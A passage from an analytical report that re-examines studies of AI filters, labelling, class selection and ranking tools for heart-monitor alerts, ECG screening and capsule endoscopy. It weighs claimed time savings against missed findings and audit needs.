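The second period could have had 745 fewer alerts only because it was shorter than a year. At the earlier rate of 4,261 a year, the monitors would have generated 3,516 alerts in 9.9 months, or by late March 2026. If the researchers stopped collecting data before then, the monitors were generating alerts faster than in the first year. The 41% figure is therefore unreliable, but the 29% figure holds either way because both of its numbers come from the same period. If the second period was shorter than a year, the AI would also suppress more than 1,007 alerts in a full year.

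The drop in alerts may also have ordinary explanations. Staff may have reprogrammed some monitors, and patients with unusually many alerts one year often have fewer the next. From time to time, 104 of the patients lost their connection to remote monitoring, and a disconnected monitor sends no alerts.

The sites differed widely. In the table, "generated" means alerts that staff would have seen without the AI, and the last column shows the researchers' projection.

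| Site | Patients | Alerts before | Generated after | Suppressed by AI | Seen by staff after | Projected hours saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 2,360 | 1,802 | 599 | 1,203 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 242 | 1,716 | 1,439 | 339 | 1,100 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 56 | 112 | 178 | 31 | 147 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 54 | 73 | 97 | 38 | 59 | 0.1 |
| All | 445 | 4,261 | 3,516 | 1,007 | 2,509 | 3.6 |

Site 1 had 21% of the patients and 59% of the suppressed alerts. At site 3, staff saw more alerts after the switch-on than before it, because the monitors generated more than the AI removed. No single site's change was statistically significant. (The published p-value of 0.97 for site 1 is probably a misprint for 0.097, which is what its confidence interval implies.)

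Alexander and colleagues estimated the time saved by multiplying the 1,007 suppressed alerts by 11 to 13 minutes each, which gives 185 to 218 hours a year. They were right to use 1,007 rather than 1,752. They acknowledge that they took the minutes from earlier research and timed nobody at the four hospitals.

They describe the result as about four hours a week of "virtual physiologist" capacity. Those hours are spread over four hospitals. Site 1 might turn its two hours into an extra clinic, but sites 3 and 4 would each gain only seven or eight minutes a week, too little to redeploy. If the hospitals pooled their alert review in one team, the whole saving would go to the same people and be more useful.

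### A few patients send most of the alerts

In the Scottish study, 7% of the patients produced more than 90% of the alerts. If those shares held in the first year, about 31 patients produced about 124 alerts each, while the other 414 averaged one. If six of those 31 patients had stopped producing alerts, that would have been enough to remove 745 alerts.

A small clinic's workload depends on whether it follows one or two patients who generate many alerts. Sites 3 and 4 averaged two alerts or fewer per patient in the first year, so they probably had almost no such patients. A forecast that multiplies the average workload per patient by the number of patients will be wrong for most small clinics.

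Staff may also save time by adjusting the monitors that send the most alerts, one patient at a time. In *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming*, clinics changed the settings of 230 monitors, mostly by making the alert criteria stricter, and those patients' alerts fell by a median of 78%. If alerts from the 31 Scottish patients fell by the same proportion, staff would see about 3,000 fewer a year, three times the number the AI suppressed. Changing the settings at a clinic visit takes about 40 minutes per patient, or 21 hours for all 31.

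That comparison overstates the benefit of reprogramming. Clinics tend to change a monitor's settings when it is sending the most alerts, and some monitors would have sent fewer later anyway. The European patients had a different manufacturer's device, and a median reduction doesn't translate directly into a total reduction. Stricter criteria can also cause monitors to miss real arrhythmias. Still, the potential saving is large enough that a clinic should sort its patients by number of alerts before it buys a filter.

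Some of these patients have a weak signal. Arabia, Calvi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence*, found that every false alert that remained after AccuRhythm AI filtering came from a patient whose R wave, the tall spike in each heartbeat, measured under 0.4 millivolts. The position of the implant affects the size of that spike, so careful placement during the operation is part of the remedy.

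Clinics can also reduce review work without AI. *Experiences with implantable loop recorders in syncope patients* (2026), which covers 204 patients with unexplained fainting, explores a schedule based on symptoms for people with many false alerts. The clinic in Rovereto, Italy, described in *Remote Monitoring* stopped scheduled transmissions from loop recorders in 2020 and kept only alerts. Scheduled transmissions were 31% of the total in the European reprogramming study. If a clinic takes such steps before it adds an AI filter, the filter has less to remove, so the order of the changes affects how much of the time saved is attributed to AI.

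### The US heart monitor study

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* covered 19,320 patients at 140 clinics. Of these, 6,109 had Medtronic's LINQ II monitor with AccuRhythm AI, and the rest had monitors from four manufacturers, none with a filter that hides alerts. The researchers counted non-actionable alerts, meaning those that technicians had dismissed, and scaled the counts to a clinic with 600 patients. The result was 5,078 such alerts a year without AI and 2,110 with it.

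Multiplying the difference of 2,968 alerts by 11.3 minutes per alert gives 559 hours, or $29,470 at $52.71 an hour. Halving the time per alert would halve both results. Their confidence intervals do not account for uncertainty in this time, because the calculation treats 11.3 minutes as fixed.

The alert counts are real, but they compare different devices rather than the same devices with and without AI. The manufacturer alone makes a large difference to the counts.

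| Monitor | Patients | Non-actionable alerts per 600 patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic LINQ II, with AI | 6,109 | 2,110 |
| Other Medtronic | 4,606 | 4,295 |
| Biotronik | 2,558 | 4,232 |
| Abbott | 3,312 | 4,481 |
| Boston Scientific | 2,735 | 7,907 |

Leaving out the Boston Scientific monitors lowers the average without AI from 5,078 to about 4,340 and the reduction from 58% to 51%. The closest comparison is between LINQ II and Medtronic's other monitors, which gives a projected saving of 412 hours. Even in that comparison, patients with the newer model may have received their implants more recently or for different reasons.

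The number of alerts depends heavily on why patients have the implant. In *Implantable cardiac monitors*, patients with fainting or near-fainting generated 212 ECG strips a year, compared with 82 for patients with unexplained stroke using the same device. A group with more stroke patients would therefore have fewer alerts even without AI filtering. The US analysis did not adjust for any factors, including age, the reason for the implant and the alert settings.

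The definition of non-actionable also includes real arrhythmias that the clinic already knew about, and a filter that removes only false alerts should leave those in.

The 559 hours apply to a clinic that reviews its own alerts. The data came from Octagos Health, a company the 140 clinics had paid to review their transmissions, and its technicians had dismissed all of these alerts before any clinician saw them. A filter would therefore save time for Octagos, and the clinics would benefit only if the company lowered its price.

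The projected saving of $29,470 a year is $49 per patient, or about $147 over three years of monitoring. Compared with Medtronic's other monitors, the saving is $109 over three years. In an editorial on the study, *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, Avari Silva and Pompa (2025) expect monitors with AI to cost more up front. If the extra price exceeds these savings, the clinic loses money even if it turns every saved hour into cash. The Scottish hospitals avoided that problem because AccuRhythm runs on Medtronic's servers, and 438 of their 445 patients had an older model that received the filter after implantation.

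The dollar figure is probably too low in one respect, because it is based on medical assistants doing half the work. In the American clinics that Seiler and colleagues observed, technicians and medical assistants did only 10% of the transmission review, and most of the staff who did the rest cost more.

Medtronic, which sells LINQ II, paid the article's open-access fee. Two authors are Medtronic employees and shareholders, and two others hold shares in Octagos. Avari Silva is a consultant for Medtronic.

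### Where the 11 minutes come from

Both studies take their timings from the 2021 stopwatch study by Seiler and colleagues. Timing people at work, known as the time-and-motion method, is better than asking staff how long tasks take, because it includes the small administrative jobs that people forget. But staff may behave differently when they are being timed, and the few days observed may not be typical.

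An outside observer spent one working week at each clinic. Remote review had 17 possible steps, and staff often did not do them in sequence, so the observer timed each step separately. The researchers then multiplied each step's average time by the likelihood that a transmission needs it, and added up the results. Some of those likelihoods came from their own observations and others from published work. The 11.3 minutes for a heart monitor transmission is therefore a calculated total, not a review timed from start to finish.

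Only 568 of the 4,828 timings, or 12%, concerned heart monitors. The others were for pacemakers and defibrillators.

The number 11.3 also appears twice in the results, with different meanings. Seiler and colleagues assumed that 27% of transmissions are actionable, meaning that someone has to act on them, and combined actionable and non-actionable transmissions as follows.

> United States: (0.27 × 17.3) + (0.73 × 11.3) = 12.9 minutes
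>
> Europe: (0.27 × 20.3) + (0.73 × 8.0) = 11.3 minutes

In the United States, 11.3 minutes is the time for a non-actionable transmission, so the US study used the right number for its purpose. In Europe, 11.3 minutes is the average over all transmissions, including those that lead to action. The Scottish study used overall averages of 11 to 13 minutes, but the alerts that the AI suppressed as false count as non-actionable, and non-actionable transmissions took European staff 8.0 minutes. At 8.0 minutes each, the 1,007 alerts come to 134 hours instead of 185 to 218. The 8.0-minute figure is the natural choice for Scotland because three of the four European clinics behind it were British.

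Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier single-centre estimate of 11.5 minutes in support, but the reference they give for it is Seiler's study. Other publications that seem to agree are also repeating Seiler's measurements. Medtronic's forecast that its filter would save more than 186 hours a year for every 200 patients with its older monitor uses the 11.3 minutes, as does the European reprogramming study. *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, a survey of clinics in Australia and New Zealand, repeats Seiler's yearly hours per patient and calls for studies that track time directly.

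Five of the nine people who wrote the 2021 study worked for Medtronic, and two worked for Deloitte, the consulting firm. One of the Medtronic employees also co-wrote the US study. This doesn't make the measured times wrong, but Medtronic benefits from a high figure because it makes each false alert its filter removes worth more.

Other measurements are both higher and lower. The US study mentions an earlier estimate of 15 minutes per heart monitor transmission, give or take 6. *Implantable cardiac monitors*, a study with co-authors from Biotronik, which makes a competing device, reports 34 seconds per strip. The pace ranged from 27 strips an hour at one hospital (about 2 minutes each) to 150 at another (24 seconds each). The study concludes that Seiler's figures overestimate the workload for the system it tested, where reviewers move through a continuous list instead of opening each transmission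 separately. Its timings exclude the time spent contacting patients.

Medtronic's forecasts also look high compared with the later results. Medtronic (2022) predicted about 319 hours saved per 200 patients with LINQ II. Assuming 11.3 minutes per alert, the US comparison with Medtronic's other monitors gives 137 hours per 200 patients a year, and the Scottish study gives 85. The Scottish patients had fewer alerts to remove, with about 2.3 suppressed per patient a year against the 4.9 implied by the 186-hour forecast.

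### Alerts, transmissions and the minutes that disappear

Seiler gives minutes per transmission (one delivery of data from the monitor), but the Scottish and US studies apply them per alert. A transmission can carry several alerts, and an alert can cover several recorded episodes. In the European reprogramming study, patients with fainting sent 3.4 transmissions a month but recorded 26 episodes. Their median transmission carried one alert, and a quarter carried four or more.

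Alexander and colleagues use "alert", "episode" and "transmission" interchangeably, so it is unclear what the figure of 1,007 counts. If the AI suppressed four false episodes from a single transmission, staff saved one review, not four. If it suppressed three and left a fourth, staff still had to open the transmission.

Even with one alert per transmission, removing an alert may save less than the average time per alert, because that average includes tasks staff do once per session, such as logging in. Seiler and colleagues also found 17.3 minutes of work per patient per year that was not tied to any transmission, such as phone calls and reconnecting monitors. For the 445 Scottish patients, that would be 128 hours a year that the filter does not reduce.

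A clinic can estimate how much review time each alert adds by comparing busy and quiet weeks in its own records. Suppose staff spend 6 hours on review in a week with 40 alerts, and 10 hours in a week with 100. The 60 extra alerts took 4 hours, or 4 minutes each, which leaves 3 hours and 20 minutes of review time each week that doesn't depend on the number of alerts. The average in the quiet week is 9 minutes per alert, so a clinic that multiplied its suppressed alerts by 9 would claim more than twice the time it saved. Comparing a dozen weeks instead of two would give a more stable estimate.

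### How the saving changes with minutes per alert

The table recalculates both studies' results at 2, 5 and 11 minutes per alert. Two minutes is about what the slowest hospital in *Implantable cardiac monitors* took. Five is roughly right if an American non-actionable transmission carries two alerts, and eleven is close to the assumption in both studies. The second row subtracts an illustrative one hour a week for audit, upkeep and the other added work in the net formula.

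| Source of the saving | Alerts removed per year | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 445 patients, suppressed by AI | 1,007 | 34 hours | 84 hours | 185 hours |
| The same, minus one hour of added work a week | 1,007 | −18 hours | 32 hours | 133 hours |
| Scotland, whole fall in alerts | 1,752 | 58 hours | 146 hours | 321 hours |
| US, 600 patients, against Medtronic's other monitors | 2,185 | 73 hours | 182 hours | 401 hours |
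| US, 600 patients, against all other monitors | 2,968 | 99 hours | 247 hours | 544 hours |

At 2 minutes per alert, the Scottish hospitals would lose time overall if the AI added as little as 39 minutes of work a week between them. At 11 minutes, it could add three and a half hours a week before they lost time. For the US clinic, the $29,470 falls to about $5,200 at 2 minutes per alert, or less than $9 per patient a year.

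## Choosing which parts of the recording reviewers see

AccuRhythm saves time by withholding alerts from staff. Software can also label doubtful material but leave it on screen, flag only some kinds of abnormality, put the most likely findings first, or let the reader correct and rerun its analysis. These designs differ in how much work they save and what they leave out of view, and some make it much harder than others to return to the full recording.

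### Hiding alerts

The implanted monitor uses built-in rules to select which episodes to send. On Medtronic's servers, AccuRhythm's neural network then checks episodes the monitor labelled atrial fibrillation or pause, and suppresses those it classifies as false. Staff still see the episodes it classifies as true and those it cannot classify. The filter does not check alerts for slow and fast rhythms, so all of those reach the clinic.

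*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* reports that the validation for the LINQ II monitor used 1,856 atrial fibrillation episodes from 955 patients and 2,766 pause episodes from 382 patients. Medtronic's *AccuRhythm™ AI algorithms* gives separate results for the older Reveal LINQ.

| | LINQ II | Reveal LINQ |
|---|---|---|
| False atrial fibrillation alerts removed | 88.2% | 89.5% |
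| True atrial fibrillation alerts kept | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| False pause alerts removed | 97.4% | 78.4% |
| True pause alerts kept | 100% | 99.9% |

By these figures, the filter hides about 8 of every 1,000 true atrial fibrillation alerts from a LINQ II and 18 of every 1,000 from a Reveal LINQ. In the summary that the FDA (2023) published when it cleared the filter for the Reveal LINQ, Medtronic states that the results met the planned criteria but gives neither the criteria nor the results. Medtronic's safety statement for the LINQ II, *LINQ II™ ICM ISW*, includes a precaution that the system may judge a true episode false and suppress it.

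Some episodes skip the filter under bypass rules, which exist to protect events that could matter clinically. Alexander and colleagues list four kinds:

- episodes that coincide with symptoms
- atrial fibrillation lasting more than an hour
- infrequent pauses
- pauses on monitors with certain pause settings

Any true atrial fibrillation that the filter hides should therefore have lasted an hour or less and had no recorded symptom. The pause rules are harder to interpret because Alexander and colleagues do not define "infrequent" or name the settings. A clinic that monitors people for fainting should ask Medtronic for the definition and the settings.

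The bypass rules also let false alerts through, which is one reason the reductions are smaller in clinics than in the validation. In 800 patients, Arabia and colleagues found that the filter cut false pause alerts by 62% but false atrial fibrillation alerts by only 33%.

The share of remaining alerts that are true also depends on how many false ones the monitor produces before filtering. In *Accuracy of implantable loop recorders*, Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues had physicians check 25,826 alerts from 1,140 patients with monitors from four manufacturers. Even with the AccuRhythm filter, 56% of the LINQ II's atrial fibrillation alerts were true. The data ran from January 2022 to March 2023, before Medtronic improved the filter. According to Medtronic (2023), the first release removed 74.1% of false atrial fibrillation alerts, and the release applied to all LINQ II monitors in July 2023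 removes 88.2%.

If the 74.1% held in this sample, the monitors generated about three false atrial fibrillation alerts for every true one. The newer release would then raise the share of true alerts from 56% to about 74%. For slow and fast rhythms, which AccuRhythm does not filter, only 36% and 29% of the LINQ II's alerts were true.

Abbott and Implicity also sell filters. Abbott's Assert-IQ monitor hides atrial fibrillation and pause episodes from clinicians if its AI classifies them as false, according to the FDA clearance text that Innolitics reproduces. Implicity, which runs a monitoring platform, has an add-on that rechecks the monitor's diagnosis. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* reports that the add-on reclassified 215 of 283 false episodes as normal and kept 509 of 516 abnormal ones. The test used only one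 episode per diagnosis from each patient, so that a few patients could not dominate the result. In a real clinic, a few patients account for much of the workload, so the saving depends on how well the filter handles their signals.

Reviewing suppressed alerts is difficult with this design. The Scottish hospitals could count the alerts AccuRhythm had suppressed (887 for atrial fibrillation and 120 for pauses), so the system keeps some record, but a count does not show the heart rhythm. Before switching on a filter, a clinic should check whether staff can open the suppressed strips, and for how long. Even then, staff would see only what the monitor saved. Capsule endoscopy software that hides frames is easier to check because the complete video still exists.

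### Marking suspected false detections

Biotronik's SmartECG labels strips from the company's BioMonitor IV implant as true, false or impossible to evaluate, and leaves all of them in the list. It covers atrial fibrillation, pauses, and slow and fast rhythms. It does not label the strips that patients trigger themselves, which can be informative even when the rhythm is normal. The software uses AI only for atrial fibrillation, for which its settings range from very sensitive to very specific.

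*Implantable cardiac monitors* tested SmartECG on 61,517 strips from 368 patients, using recordings from the previous model. SmartECG labelled 42.8% of the strips false, including 86% of the pauses but only 29% of the slow rhythms. If staff skip the strips labelled false, they review 84 per patient a year instead of 147, which takes 48 minutes instead of 83.

The study timed ordinary review but not review with the labels. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each of the 63 labelled strips instead of skipping it, the yearly saving falls from about 36 minutes to 25. The remaining strips may also take longer than the 34-second average, because many of the obvious errors are gone.

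To find out what staff would miss by skipping the strips SmartECG labelled false, a board of physicians judged 2,000 strips, 500 for each type of rhythm. They found 708 true arrhythmias, 15 of which SmartECG had labelled false.

| Rhythm | True arrhythmias | Labelled false by SmartECG |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 114 | 5 (4.4%) |
| Slow rhythm | 279 | 6 (2.2%) |
| Fast rhythm | 230 | 4 (1.7%) |
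| Pause | 85 | 0 |

(The article's text says that slow rhythms had no rejections, but according to its counts, pauses had none.) Adjusted for how often each type occurs, the loss is 2.6%. In 12 of the 15 patients, SmartECG accepted another episode of the same arrhythmia before the rejected one or within three days after it, and in a thirteenth it accepted a pause on the same day. For the other two, SmartECG evaluated no further episode of that type, so skipping the strip might have led to a missed diagnosis.

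Applying the board's findings to the whole set suggests that about 1 in 50 of the strips labelled false showed a real arrhythmia, or a little over one per patient a year. The estimate is rough because the sample took the earliest strips from each patient, which gave less weight to patients with many alerts. Filtering also leaves many false strips. Only 23% of the atrial fibrillation strips in the sample were true, the same share that Kamsani and colleagues found for that BioMonitor model, and skipping the strips labelled false would raise it only to about 40%.

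A service that tells staff to skip every labelled strip takes on much the same risk as one that hides them, but it can change that instruction without asking the manufacturer. For example, it can have staff read everything for a patient who has just fainted. Even with marking, staff can't see events that were never sent to them, and the BioMonitor IV sends at most five arrhythmia strips a day.

In a capsule video, where the reader still watches every frame, marking saves less, as the 23% saving with SEE-AI showed.

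### Choosing which classes to flag

A screening programme may be looking for one condition while its software detects many. Flagging only the relevant classes reduces reviewers' work without a better algorithm. The SAFER programme in England tests whether screening older people for atrial fibrillation prevents strokes. In its feasibility study, 2,141 people aged 65 or over held a small ECG device between their thumbs for 30 seconds, four times a day, for one to four weeks. They made 162,515 recordings.

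Pandiaraja, Brimicombe and colleagues (2020), in *Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*, calculated how many reviews a screening study would have needed under four settings. In the study, an algorithm sorted each recording by signal quality and rhythm. A nurse checked the flagged recordings and corrected the algorithm's mistakes, and two cardiologists independently read those that remained. They found atrial fibrillation in 54 participants.

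| Recordings the algorithm flags | Nurse reviews | Cardiologist reviews, both readers | Total | Participants found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormal rhythm, or low quality | 20,155 | 10,010 | 30,165 | 54 |
| Any abnormal rhythm | 15,421 | 9,140 | 24,561 | 54 |
| Irregular throughout, or fast and regular | 11,975 | 6,598 | 18,573 | 54 |
| Irregular throughout | 11,748 | 6,396 | 18,144 | 53 |

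Switching from the broadest setting to the one for irregular or fast rhythms removes 11,592 reviews, or 38%, without losing anyone. At 20 seconds per review, an estimate that a later SAFER paper quotes, this saves about 64 hours, including 45 hours of the nurse's time.

Dropping the fast regular recordings as well saves another 429 reviews, or about two and a half hours of work, but misses one participant, whose diagnosis rested on such a recording. The narrowest setting already needs 342 reviews for each person it finds, so finding the extra person takes only slightly more work than finding each of the others. The main SAFER trial uses the setting that keeps both classes. In STROKESTOP, an earlier Swedish screening study, flagging only irregular recordings would have found 95% of the people with atrial fibrillation.

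The chosen setting leaves 4,734 low-quality recordings unread, along with 3,446 that the algorithm flagged for other reasons, such as a very slow heart rate, a pause of more than 2.2 seconds or frequent extra beats. Some of these findings could matter to the patient. A service that uses this setting should tell participants and their doctors that it no longer looks for them.

Nobody reads the roughly 142,000 recordings that the algorithm called normal and of good quality under any setting. Pandiaraja and colleagues assume that these contain no atrial fibrillation, because earlier work found it in only about one in 11,600 such recordings. At that rate, about 12 of them would contain atrial fibrillation, though some of those could belong to participants who were diagnosed anyway.

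The settings have been compared only retrospectively, and the number of participants with atrial fibrillation is uncertain. The later SAFER paper reports 65 in the same study, not 54, and does not explain the difference. The estimate of cardiologist workload is probably too high, because in practice a cardiologist could stop reading a participant's recordings after finding one with atrial fibrillation.

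### Putting the likeliest findings first

That stopping rule works better if the recordings most likely to show atrial fibrillation come first. *Prioritising electrocardiograms for manual review to improve the efficiency of atrial fibrillation* (Adeniji, Brimicombe and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple model for ordering the SAFER recordings that the algorithm had flagged as irregular or fast. The model uses the RR interval, the time between heartbeats.

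> Log-odds of atrial fibrillation = 3.8 + 0.033 × RR variability (%) − 0.0055 × mean RR interval (milliseconds)

In the study's data, a typical recording with atrial fibrillation had a variability of 16.5% and a mean interval of 723 milliseconds, which gives a score of about 0.37, or a probability of 59%. A typical recording without it had 14.3% and 870 milliseconds, which gives 38%. These probabilities are too high for real screening, because nearly half of the recordings used to build the model showed atrial fibrillation, but only their order matters here. The two typical scores are close together, so the model ranks a recording with atrial fibrillation above one without it only about 72% of the time.

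Adeniji and colleagues tested the ordering on 11,443 recordings from 1,521 participants, 48 of whom had atrial fibrillation. The reviewer stops at the first recording that shows atrial fibrillation. The thresholds in the table also let the reviewer skip recordings with low scores. The hours assume that each review takes 20 seconds.

| Method | Reviews | Hours | Participants found |
|---|---|---|---|
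| In the order recorded | 10,293 | 57 | 48 |
| Likeliest first | 9,950 | 55 | 48 |
| Likeliest first, 25% threshold | 7,455 | 41 | 48 |
| Likeliest first, 50% threshold | 4,885 | 27 | 46 |
| Likeliest first, 75% threshold | 2,375 | 13 | 40 |

Ordering alone cuts the reviews for people with atrial fibrillation by 74%, from 463 to 120, but cuts total reviews by only 3%. Another 9,830 reviews are for people without the condition, and the reviewer must look at all of their recordings to rule it out. Even a perfect ordering could therefore have saved no more than about 4% of all reviews.

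The thresholds save much more because they shorten the review for people without the condition. Moving from the 75% threshold to the 50% one finds six more people and takes 418 extra reviews for each of them, or a little over two hours. Moving from 50% to 25% finds two more and takes 1,285 extra reviews for each, or about seven hours. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke about fivefold and anticoagulant drugs reduce that risk by about 60%, so finding one more person may well justify seven hours of review. Adeniji and colleagues leave open whether a threshold would be cost-effective. They also left out about a quarter of the participants with atrial fibrillation because reviewers had not labelled any of their individual recordings, so the counts of missed people are uncertain.

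#### A hundred frames from a capsule video

TOP100, a feature of Medtronic's software for the PillCam capsule, selects the 100 frames of the small bowel most likely to show disease. A standard video has about 50,000 frames, so the reader sees about one in 500. The full video remains available in the same software.

Devanand, Caranfil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool*, studied 1,374 examinations at a hospital in Sheffield. One expert had already read each full video for the patient's care. Another expert, who did not know the result, looked only at the 100 frames TOP100 selected. The experts reached a diagnosis in 36.0% of examinations from the full video and 27.5% from the TOP100 frames, a gap of 8.5 percentage points, or about 117 examinations. Devanand and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar gaps of 7 and 9 percentage points.

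| Finding | Share of examinations with the finding that TOP100 detected |
|---|---|
| Active bleeding | 64% |
| Abnormal blood vessels | 58% |
| Ulcers | 55% |
| Erosions (shallow breaks in the lining) | 43% |
| Narrowing of the bowel | 39% |
| Tumours or polyps | 20% |
| Bulges | 9% |

The results for tumours are especially worrying. Among patients tested because of suspected masses or inherited polyp conditions, TOP100 gave a diagnosis in 28%, against 56% for the full reading. One possible cause is that TOP100 selects a fixed number of frames. If an inflamed bowel produces hundreds of suspicious frames, a tumour that appears in only three may not be selected.

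Devanand and colleagues describe ulcer detection in inflammatory bowel disease as comparable between TOP100 and full reading, at 59.1% and 55.3%. But both percentages are TOP100's sensitivity, one for those patients and the other for the whole group. The comparison is also slightly unfair to TOP100 because it treats the full reading as correct.

Devanand and colleagues conclude that a negative TOP100 result cannot rule out disease, but that the tool may help decide which videos to read first. The percentages for active bleeding correspond to 45 examinations where the TOP100 reader reported bleeding, 32 of them correctly, and 18 where only the full reading found it. Reading those 45 videos first would give most of the bleeding patients a full reading sooner. The other 18 would be read in the usual order.

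#### A ranked list of possible polyps

Gilabert and colleagues' AI-Tool for colon capsules also shows the frames most likely to contain polyps first, but the reader decides when to stop. The reader can display a heatmap of the area that led the software to suspect a polyp. The tool helps most with polyps that appear only briefly. Nurses using it found 80% of the polyps visible in fewer than four frames, compared with 58% when they watched the video in order.

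The percentages that Gilabert and colleagues report show how many more polyps the nurses found with extra time. Over 27 sessions with the tool, the nurses had 82 chances to find a polyp, counting each polyp once for every nurse who read its video. They had found 69 after ten minutes, 71 after twenty and 72 after thirty. The last twenty minutes of each session therefore added up to nine hours and produced three more detections.

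Reading for longer would have recovered some of the ten misses, but not all. Four polyps scored no higher than 15%, and no nurse reached them within the 30 minutes. The tool showed other polyps with high scores, but the nurses dismissed them. Reviewers can still watch the full video in the ordinary viewing software, which the tool is meant to complement.

#### When a reader may stop

Whether a reviewer can stop early depends on the clinical question. One clear recording of atrial fibrillation is enough to diagnose it, so the SAFER reviewer can stop there. A reviewer who needs to know how much atrial fibrillation a patient has, or how far Crohn's disease extends, has to continue.

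For colon capsules, whether the reader should keep searching after finding a polyp depends on the next test. A polyp of 6 mm or more usually leads to a colonoscopy, which will examine the whole colon, so further searching may add little. If the first polyp is in the lower bowel and the plan is a flexible sigmoidoscopy, the reader should continue, because that test would not reach a polyp higher up.

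Stopping without a finding is riskier. A time limit or a fixed number of frames ignores how much suspicious material remains, so in the recordings with the most of it, review stops while the unread frames still have high scores. A minimum score applies the same cutoff to every recording, and a service can test that cutoff on recordings that staff have already read in full. A service that has not tested it should have readers review all the flagged material before they call a recording negative, and should not treat an examination as normal because the TOP100 shows no findings.

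### Correcting the AI and running it again

The designs above determine which parts of the recording a reader sees, but in Holter reading the whole trace is usually available, and much of the work is correcting the software's labels. Fleury, Dubois and colleagues (2024) built software that lets a cardiologist correct a long stretch of recording at once (*A deep learning modular ECG approach for cardiologist assisted adjudication*).

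The software labels each minute as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter. Separate neural networks analyze the regularity of the heartbeat, the small P wave that normally precedes each beat, and the raw signal. Another network combines their results, and a final step also uses the minutes before and after. The cardiologist sees the labels under the heart-rate trend and the ECG, and can switch off either of the two leads or any of the modules with buttons. Rerunning the analysis on 24 hours of data takes a few seconds.

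In one patient with permanent atrial fibrillation, the signal from the heart's upper chambers was not reaching the lower chambers, which were beating regularly at 44 beats a minute. Because the heartbeat was regular, the software labelled 194 minutes as flutter, and switching off the regularity module corrected all of them. In another patient, flutter was easier to see in one lead than in the other, and switching off the poorer lead corrected 237 minutes that the software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Telling the two conditions apart matters because doctors often treat flutter with a procedure to destroy the responsible tissue, while they may treat atrial fibrillation with drugs.

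Fleury and colleagues tested the software on 186 recordings. In 15 of them, it labelled fewer than 90% of the minutes correctly. Switching off one module fixed seven of these, all of which had started at 82% or better. It fixed none of the six worst, including a normal recording in which the software had labelled 1,150 of 1,182 minutes as an arrhythmia.

Rerunning also depends on the cardiologist noticing a problem. The software missed one patient's only episode of atrial fibrillation, which lasted two minutes. It detected the episode when the final step was switched off, but a cardiologist looking at a recording labelled entirely normal would have no reason to try that. Another risk is that a cardiologist can keep switching modules off until the software's output matches their first impression. Saving both versions of the analysis would let a colleague check the change.

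The study did not measure reading time. It used recordings with less than a minute of noise per hour and left out some similar arrhythmias. Four of its five authors work for or advise MicroPort, which makes the recorder.

### Matching the design to the task

| Design | Evidence on work saved | What reviewers may not see | Getting back to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding: AccuRhythm | 29% of alerts in the Scottish hospitals | Atrial fibrillation and pause alerts judged false, apart from those covered by the bypass rules | Depends on access to suppressed strips; no continuous recording |
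| Marking: SmartECG | Up to 43% of strips, if staff skip the labelled ones | Nothing that the monitor sent, unless staff skip it | Already on screen |
| Choosing classes: SAFER | 38% of reviews, with nobody lost | Low-quality recordings and other rhythm problems | Open the stored recordings |
| Ranking: SAFER model | 3% of reviews, or 28% with a threshold that lost nobody | Recordings below the threshold | Open the stored recordings |
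| Ranking: AI-Tool | 30 minutes instead of 47, with more polyps found | Frames ranked below the stopping point | Continue down the list or open the video |
| Ranking: TOP100 | Not timed | All but 100 frames | Open the video |
| Correcting and rerunning: Holter software | Not timed | Nothing | Already on screen |

Hiding alerts makes sense when they are numerous and mostly false, and the patient is likely to have the same arrhythmia again. Atrial fibrillation in a patient with an implanted monitor often fits this description, and the one-hour bypass rule keeps the longer episodes visible to reviewers. Unexplained fainting fits it less well, because a single pause may be enough to make the diagnosis. A clinic with many such patients would be better off with marking, or should at least confirm that infrequent pauses always bypass the filter. Marking also makes sense while a service is still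 learning how far to trust its software, although it will save less time.

Choosing classes is the easiest change for a large screening programme with one target condition, and it works with the programme's existing software. It is poorly suited to a general heart-monitoring service, where the doctor who ordered the test expects to hear about any serious rhythm problem.

Ranking by itself saves the most time when many patients have the finding and one example is enough to confirm it. When few patients have it, as in screening, most of the time saved comes from the threshold. For small-bowel capsules, the evidence supports using TOP100 to order the reading queue and then reading every video in full.

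Correcting and rerunning the analysis requires an expert who can tell from the trace which part went wrong, so it suits cardiologists more than pre-readers. It is most useful when the type of arrhythmia affects treatment. A service where ordinary Holter reading takes only about six minutes should time this method before expecting any saving.

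## Checking what the AI left out and what reviewers dismissed

Almost every design that saves time leaves some of the recording unread, so a service needs a way to find out what it misses. A finding can be missed because the AI never shows it, or because the AI shows it and the reviewer passes over it. In the European capsule study, the AI had shown 42 of the 44 lesions that AI-assisted readers missed. The two errors need different remedies. Lowering the AI's flagging threshold reveals findings it would have left out, but it also gives the reviewer more flags to clear, which could lead to more oversights.

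### Testing for each error

Staff read an audit sample of unflagged or suppressed material in full to look for findings the AI left out. A second reviewer rechecks dismissed flags to look for findings the first reviewer overlooked. The second reviewer should not know the first decision and should get some accepted flags in the same batch, because someone who knows that a colleague dismissed every strip will tend to dismiss them too. At 34 seconds a strip, the pace of the reviewers in *Implantable cardiac monitors*, rechecking 200 dismissed strips takes less than two hours.

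With capsule software that hides frames, one full reading can test for both errors. The auditor reads the whole video without seeing the AI-assisted report, then compares the findings with the report and looks up the frames for each lesion missing from it. The reviewer overlooked the lesion if those frames were in the shortened video; otherwise, the software hid it. With a filter such as AccuRhythm, the audit sample should come from the suppressed alerts, while episodes that reach staff under the bypass rules belong in the second review.

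### How many recordings to audit

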